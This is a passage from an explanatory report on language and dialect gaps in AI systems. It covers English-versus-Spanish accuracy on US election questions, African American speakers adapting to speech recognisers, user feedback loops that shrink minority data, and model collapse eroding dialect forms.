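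Equal amounts of data do not guarantee equal results. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2023 study of Irish by Lonergan and colleagues, in which a recogniser trained on a balanced mix of dialects still worked better for some dialects than for others.

### Election questions in English and Spanish

Voters need exact answers about deadlines and documents, because a wrong answer can stop them from voting. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six chatbots on such questions for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation. For each of ten US states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions and five leading questions that contained false or disputed claims. In June 2026, they asked each question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search on. They used a language model to look for possible errors in the replies to the ordinary questions,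 and seven analysts then compared those replies with official information.

Across the six chatbots, 71 per cent of the English answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, compared with 55 per cent of the Spanish ones.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English (%) | Drop in Spanish (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84 | more than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66 | 10 |
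| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64 | 24 |
| Muse Spark | 61 | 23 |

Gemini scored second best in English, but its score fell more in Spanish than Grok's or Claude's. The gap between the two languages was especially wide for one of the simplest questions, whether a person can vote by mail in their state. Only 42 per cent of the Spanish answers were complete and accurate, 35 percentage points fewer than in English.

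Nearly two-thirds of the overall drop came from answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or an accepted form of identification. The Spanish answers were no shorter than the English ones. Some mistakes came from literal translations that confused polling places with county election offices. The share of outdated or false answers was 12 per cent in English and 18 per cent in Spanish.

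The gap almost disappeared on the leading questions, where the chatbots rejected the false or misleading claim in 91 per cent of English answers and 89 per cent of Spanish ones. De la Fuente and colleagues think this is because news outlets have already checked many of these claims. Rejecting a claim is also easier than listing every document that a state accepts.

The average gap is too large to be due to chance, but the results for single models are less certain. GPT-5.5 gave 134 good answers out of 150 in English and 123 in Spanish. By McNemar's test, that difference would be significant only if at most 31 questions got a good answer in one language but not the other. The scores also do not measure how often an average voter gets a bad answer, because the researchers chose states with complicated or changing rules and reached five of the six models through developers' interfaces, which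 may lack some of the safeguards in the public apps.

Although Spanish is not a low-resource language, de la Fuente suggested in an interview that ISD summarises that the chatbots were less precise in Spanish partly because they had fewer sources to draw on. A model's training data may include a huge amount of Spanish text but very little about absentee ballots in Minnesota. A language's total share of a corpus would not show this shortage.

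Differences in how the chatbots used search may also explain the gap between Spanish and English answers. When they cited sources, the mix of government, news and other sources was similar in both languages. But on the leading questions, one in six Spanish answers had no links, compared with about 3 per cent of English answers. On the ordinary questions, fewer than one in ten of the Spanish answers without sources were complete. For these answers, the chatbots probably relied on their training data instead of searching. If so, a developer could narrow the gap by making the chatbot search as reliably in Spanish as in English, without adding Spanish to the training corpus.

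## What users report and how it feeds back into the data

An error rate measures how often a system makes mistakes, but researchers have to ask users or watch them to find out what they do about those mistakes.

### Two weeks of voice errors

For *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), 30 African American users of speech recognition kept diaries for two weeks. They reported errors as they happened, in written answers and one-minute videos.

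All but two of the 30 participants said they had changed how they spoke to get better results. They repeated words, spoke more slowly or clearly, and avoided slang. Some gave up on speaking and did the task by hand. One participant spent so long correcting a dictated message that she thought she might as well have typed it, and another's phone called the wrong person. Errors left 23 of the 30 frustrated and about half of them angry. Twenty said that having to change their speech bothered them. Five blamed themselves for the errors, saying, for example, that they talked too fast.

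The researchers recruited only people who had already experienced errors and believed that their way of speaking caused them, so these figures do not describe Black users in general. They also had no comparison group, and they acknowledge that a phone can dial the wrong contact for anyone. Even in this group, eight people strongly disagreed that they had to change their speech because the technology doesn't understand people of their race, while fifteen agreed.

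Other interviews and surveys support this. Cunningham and colleagues (2024) found that speakers of African American English (AAE) often adapt their speech before a system has made a mistake, according to *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025). Cunningham and colleagues call this invisible labour, and it left people frustrated and alienated. In a 2022 study by Harrington and colleagues, older Black adults expected so much trouble with voice assistants that they were reluctant to use them for health questions.

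### Being understood and being answered

Speakers of African American English (AAE) do not clearly want the obvious remedy, a chatbot that talks the way they do. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had three language models rewrite the chatbot's lines in 100 written dialogues about subjects such as healthcare and shopping, using AAE at three strengths. Twelve university students who had grown up with AAE and still often used it rated the results. The version in Standard American English scored best on every characteristic, with large leads for trustworthiness and for suiting the chatbot's role. The strongest AAE generally scored worst.

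Eight students who rated spoken versions preferred an African American voice. The best combination was that voice with SAE wording, which did better than a Standard American voice reading the same words.

The students may have disliked the imitation more than the dialect. At the strongest setting, the models respelled words to suggest pronunciation more than three times per turn. The students said that most of the models sounded like young men, although the instructions asked for a middle-aged woman. Only the chatbot's lines were in AAE, and the user in the recordings had a Standard American voice, so the students never judged a chatbot replying to someone who spoke like them.

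Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English they would want language technology to use in seven settings. Most wanted either Standard American English (SAE) or the option to switch between SAE and African American English. Support for SAE was strongest in formal settings such as email, while people were more open to the technology automatically matching the user's variety in text messages.

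In a second part of the study, 228 Black Americans judged passages in which a model had continued someone's words. They found the AAE passages as authentic as transcripts of real speech and not mocking, whereas speakers in the earlier study by Fleisig and colleagues had taken chatbots' imitations for mockery. The difference may come from the instructions, because Sandoval and colleagues gave their models examples of real AAE to follow.

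The quality of a chatbot's language also matters to users when it mixes languages. *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025) describes a chatbot that completed a map-reading task with people while switching between Spanish and English. People generally enjoyed the switching when it was predictable. When it was random or broke the usual patterns, as in "la fork", they enjoyed the task less and did worse at it.

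Users can therefore want a model to understand their dialect without wanting it to reply in that dialect. In formal settings, many might not mind that reward models prefer SAE answers, as Mire and colleagues found. But they would still need the model to understand AAE, so a preference for SAE replies doesn't justify leaving AAE out of a corpus.

### When dissatisfied users leave

Poor service can also make the next dataset more skewed. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a developer who keeps retraining a system on data from its current users. For each group:

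users next round = users now × retention + newcomers

Retention is the fraction of the group that stays, and it falls as the group's error rises.

In an invented example, a service has 800 majority users and 200 minority users, and each round brings 160 majority newcomers and 40 minority ones. A group's error rate is 50 per cent minus 0.4 times its percentage share of the users, and each round the group loses a fraction of its users equal to its error rate. The minority starts with an error rate of 50 − 0.4 × 20 = 42 per cent, so 116 of its users stay, and the newcomers bring the total to 156. The developer then retrains the system on the new mix.

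| Round | Majority users | Minority users | Minority's share (%) | Majority's error (%) | Minority's error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 800 | 200 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 42.0 |
| 1 | 816 | 156 | 16.0 | 16.4 | 43.6 |
| 2 | 842 | 128 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 44.7 |
| 3 | 873 | 111 | 11.3 | 14.5 | 45.5 |

The minority's share settles at about 6 per cent, although the minority still makes up 20 per cent of newcomers. Most of this fall would happen without retraining, because minority users leave faster. If the error rates stayed at 18 and 42 per cent, the share would still fall to about 10 per cent.

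Two groups that start out equal can also become unequal. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, one group needs the answer −1 and the other needs 1, so a model that answers 0 serves both equally. If chance then gives one group slightly more users, the best average answer moves towards that group and the other group loses more users. With the retention formula chosen for this example, the model ends up serving only one group. This happens when improving service for one group makes it sufficiently worse for the other. The conflict between AAE and SAE is probably milder because they have so much in common.

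Hashimoto and colleagues also trained simple text-completion programs on 366,361 tweets, of which 10, 40, 50, 60 or 90 per cent were labelled AAE. For each mix, they trained one program to minimise the average loss and another with a method that ignores examples the program already predicts well and gives extra weight to those it predicts worst. The second method needs no dialect labels.

Online workers then used a program to retype ten tweets, either all AAE or all SAE. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using such a program. The researchers put the 1,000 responses into their model to simulate repeated rounds. Compared with ordinary training, the other method raised median satisfaction with AAE from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70 to 85 per cent. It lowered both only slightly for SAE.

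The workers' ratings are real, but the feedback loop was simulated, so no worker actually left and no program learned from those who stayed. The researchers also assigned the tweets regardless of how the workers spoke, so the results show how people rate help with AAE text, and AAE speakers may behave differently.

The loop also requires a product trained on data from its users. A speech recogniser may be trained on its users' recordings. Chatbot developers can use customers' ratings in post-training, but a corpus taken from Common Crawl does not shrink when someone stops using a chatbot.

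### AI use by language

If the first step of the loop is correct, people use AI less when it serves their language badly. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, using Microsoft's estimates of AI use in 147 countries. In 2025, 9.9 per cent of working-age people used AI in countries whose main language is low-resource, compared with 21.3 per cent elsewhere.

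This gap shrank from 11.4 to 2.1 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for income per person, electricity, internet access and age. By this estimate, about 12 per cent of people in the low-resource countries would use AI, instead of 10 per cent, if language were not a barrier. That would be an increase of about 20 per cent, with a margin of error from 4 to 38 per cent.

The estimate is fragile. Four statistical methods gave gaps of 1.7 to 2.3 points, but the margin of error just included zero for two of them, as it did for the 2024 data. Misra and colleagues also gave each country a single main language. Chad and the Democratic Republic of Congo count as high-resource, presumably because French is an official language there, although most people speak other languages at home. The researchers did not adjust for literacy. They conclude that better training data are the only solution,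 but they did not test whether adding data increases use.

They also found that the gap did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025. A loop in which poor service drives users away would tend to widen the gap, but one year of data is too short to rule out such a loop.

Some people switch languages instead of leaving. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. In Africa and Asia, the share of users who wrote mostly in English tended to be higher than the estimated share of the population who know English. In Europe and the Americas, it was usually lower. African languages were almost absent from the conversations. Other languages usually had less than a hundredth as much use as English, unless language models scored about 65 per cent or more on exam questions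 in them. Models averaged 41 per cent across the five African languages that had scores.

This pattern may arise because people avoid languages that chatbots handle badly, but there are other possible explanations. Early users in poorer countries may know English better than their neighbours. Many of them used the chatbot for schoolwork, which may be in English. Daepp and Slaughter also left out anyone with fewer than five conversations, so people who tried the chatbot and soon gave up are missing from the data.

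*Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) compared the languages that 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba used in different settings. Most people there speak a Creole language called Papiamentu or Papiamento. It was the main language with friends for 83 per cent of the students and with family for 74 per cent, but 67 per cent mostly used English with AI.

The students also used mostly English when they chatted with GPT-5.5 or Llama 4. The Creole and Spanish together made up 15 per cent of messages about university and 24 per cent of those about local food and culture, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bush and colleagues suggest that the students expected poor results in the Creole, but the chatbot's opening message was in English, which probably influenced them too. When one student wrote in the Creole and got a reply in Spanish, the student demanded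 "Speak Papiamentu!" in English.

A group can therefore keep using a product while its language disappears from the data. If a developer trained a model on these students' chats, the Creole would make up a far smaller share of the data than of the language they use every day. The same could happen with recordings of the people in Mengesha and colleagues' study, who changed their speech for the recogniser. Eida and colleagues describe a similar cycle in Arabic. Speakers of low-prestige dialects may avoid writing them online, which leaves less text for language technology to learn from. Eida and colleagues did not measure this, and social stigma alone could produce the same avoidance.

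### Model-written text and rare forms

A dialect's share can also fall when models write more of the text. Zaghouani (2026), in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, argues that language models can speed up work on dialect dictionaries and corpora but tend to move the language towards the standard variety and may make spelling uniform. For example, a Gulf Arabic writer may spell a word "chinna" to show how it sounds. If an editor or program changes it to "kinna", readers can no longer tell which sound the writer meant. Later models trained on such text have fewer dialect forms to learn from.

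Training models on text from other models can make this worse. Suppose again that 30 per cent of writers use "ain't" in a certain kind of sentence, and that a model learns this share exactly but generates text at a temperature of 0.5. It will use "ain't" in 15.5 per cent of such sentences. A second model that learns only from the first one's text, and generates text at the same temperature, will use it in 3.3 per cent. A third model, trained in the same way on the second one's text, will use it in 0.1 per cent.

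Rare forms can disappear by chance even at a temperature of 1. If a form occurs in 1 per cent of sentences, the chance that it is missing from a sample of 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. A model trained only on a sample without the form has no examples of it to learn from. Zaghouani cites 2024 work by Shumailov and colleagues on this problem, known as model collapse. Web corpora are far larger than 100 sentences, so only very rare forms are at risk of disappearing by chance alone, such as the AAE constructions that Deas and colleagues hardly ever found in C4.

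New human writing also limits the loss. Visokay and colleagues estimate that models have written or edited about 24 per cent of web pages. If 24 per cent of the training text in each round came from the previous model and the rest from people, "ain't" would settle at about 25 per cent instead of vanishing. It would fall further if the models' share of the text kept growing.

This route is still mostly a prediction. Zaghouani's paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. The closest measurement comes from Li and de Wynter, who found that adding model-written examples made a judge of Cornish English less accurate, but they tested only one round of training. The Yiddish part of mC4 contains machine translations, which shows that generated text does get into corpora, but not that it has driven out dialect forms.

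Zaghouani recommends labelling generated text, limiting it to perhaps 20 per cent of a dataset, and keeping the original spelling alongside any standardised version. He also advises developers to track how often dialect forms occur in successive versions of a corpus, to see whether they are disappearing.
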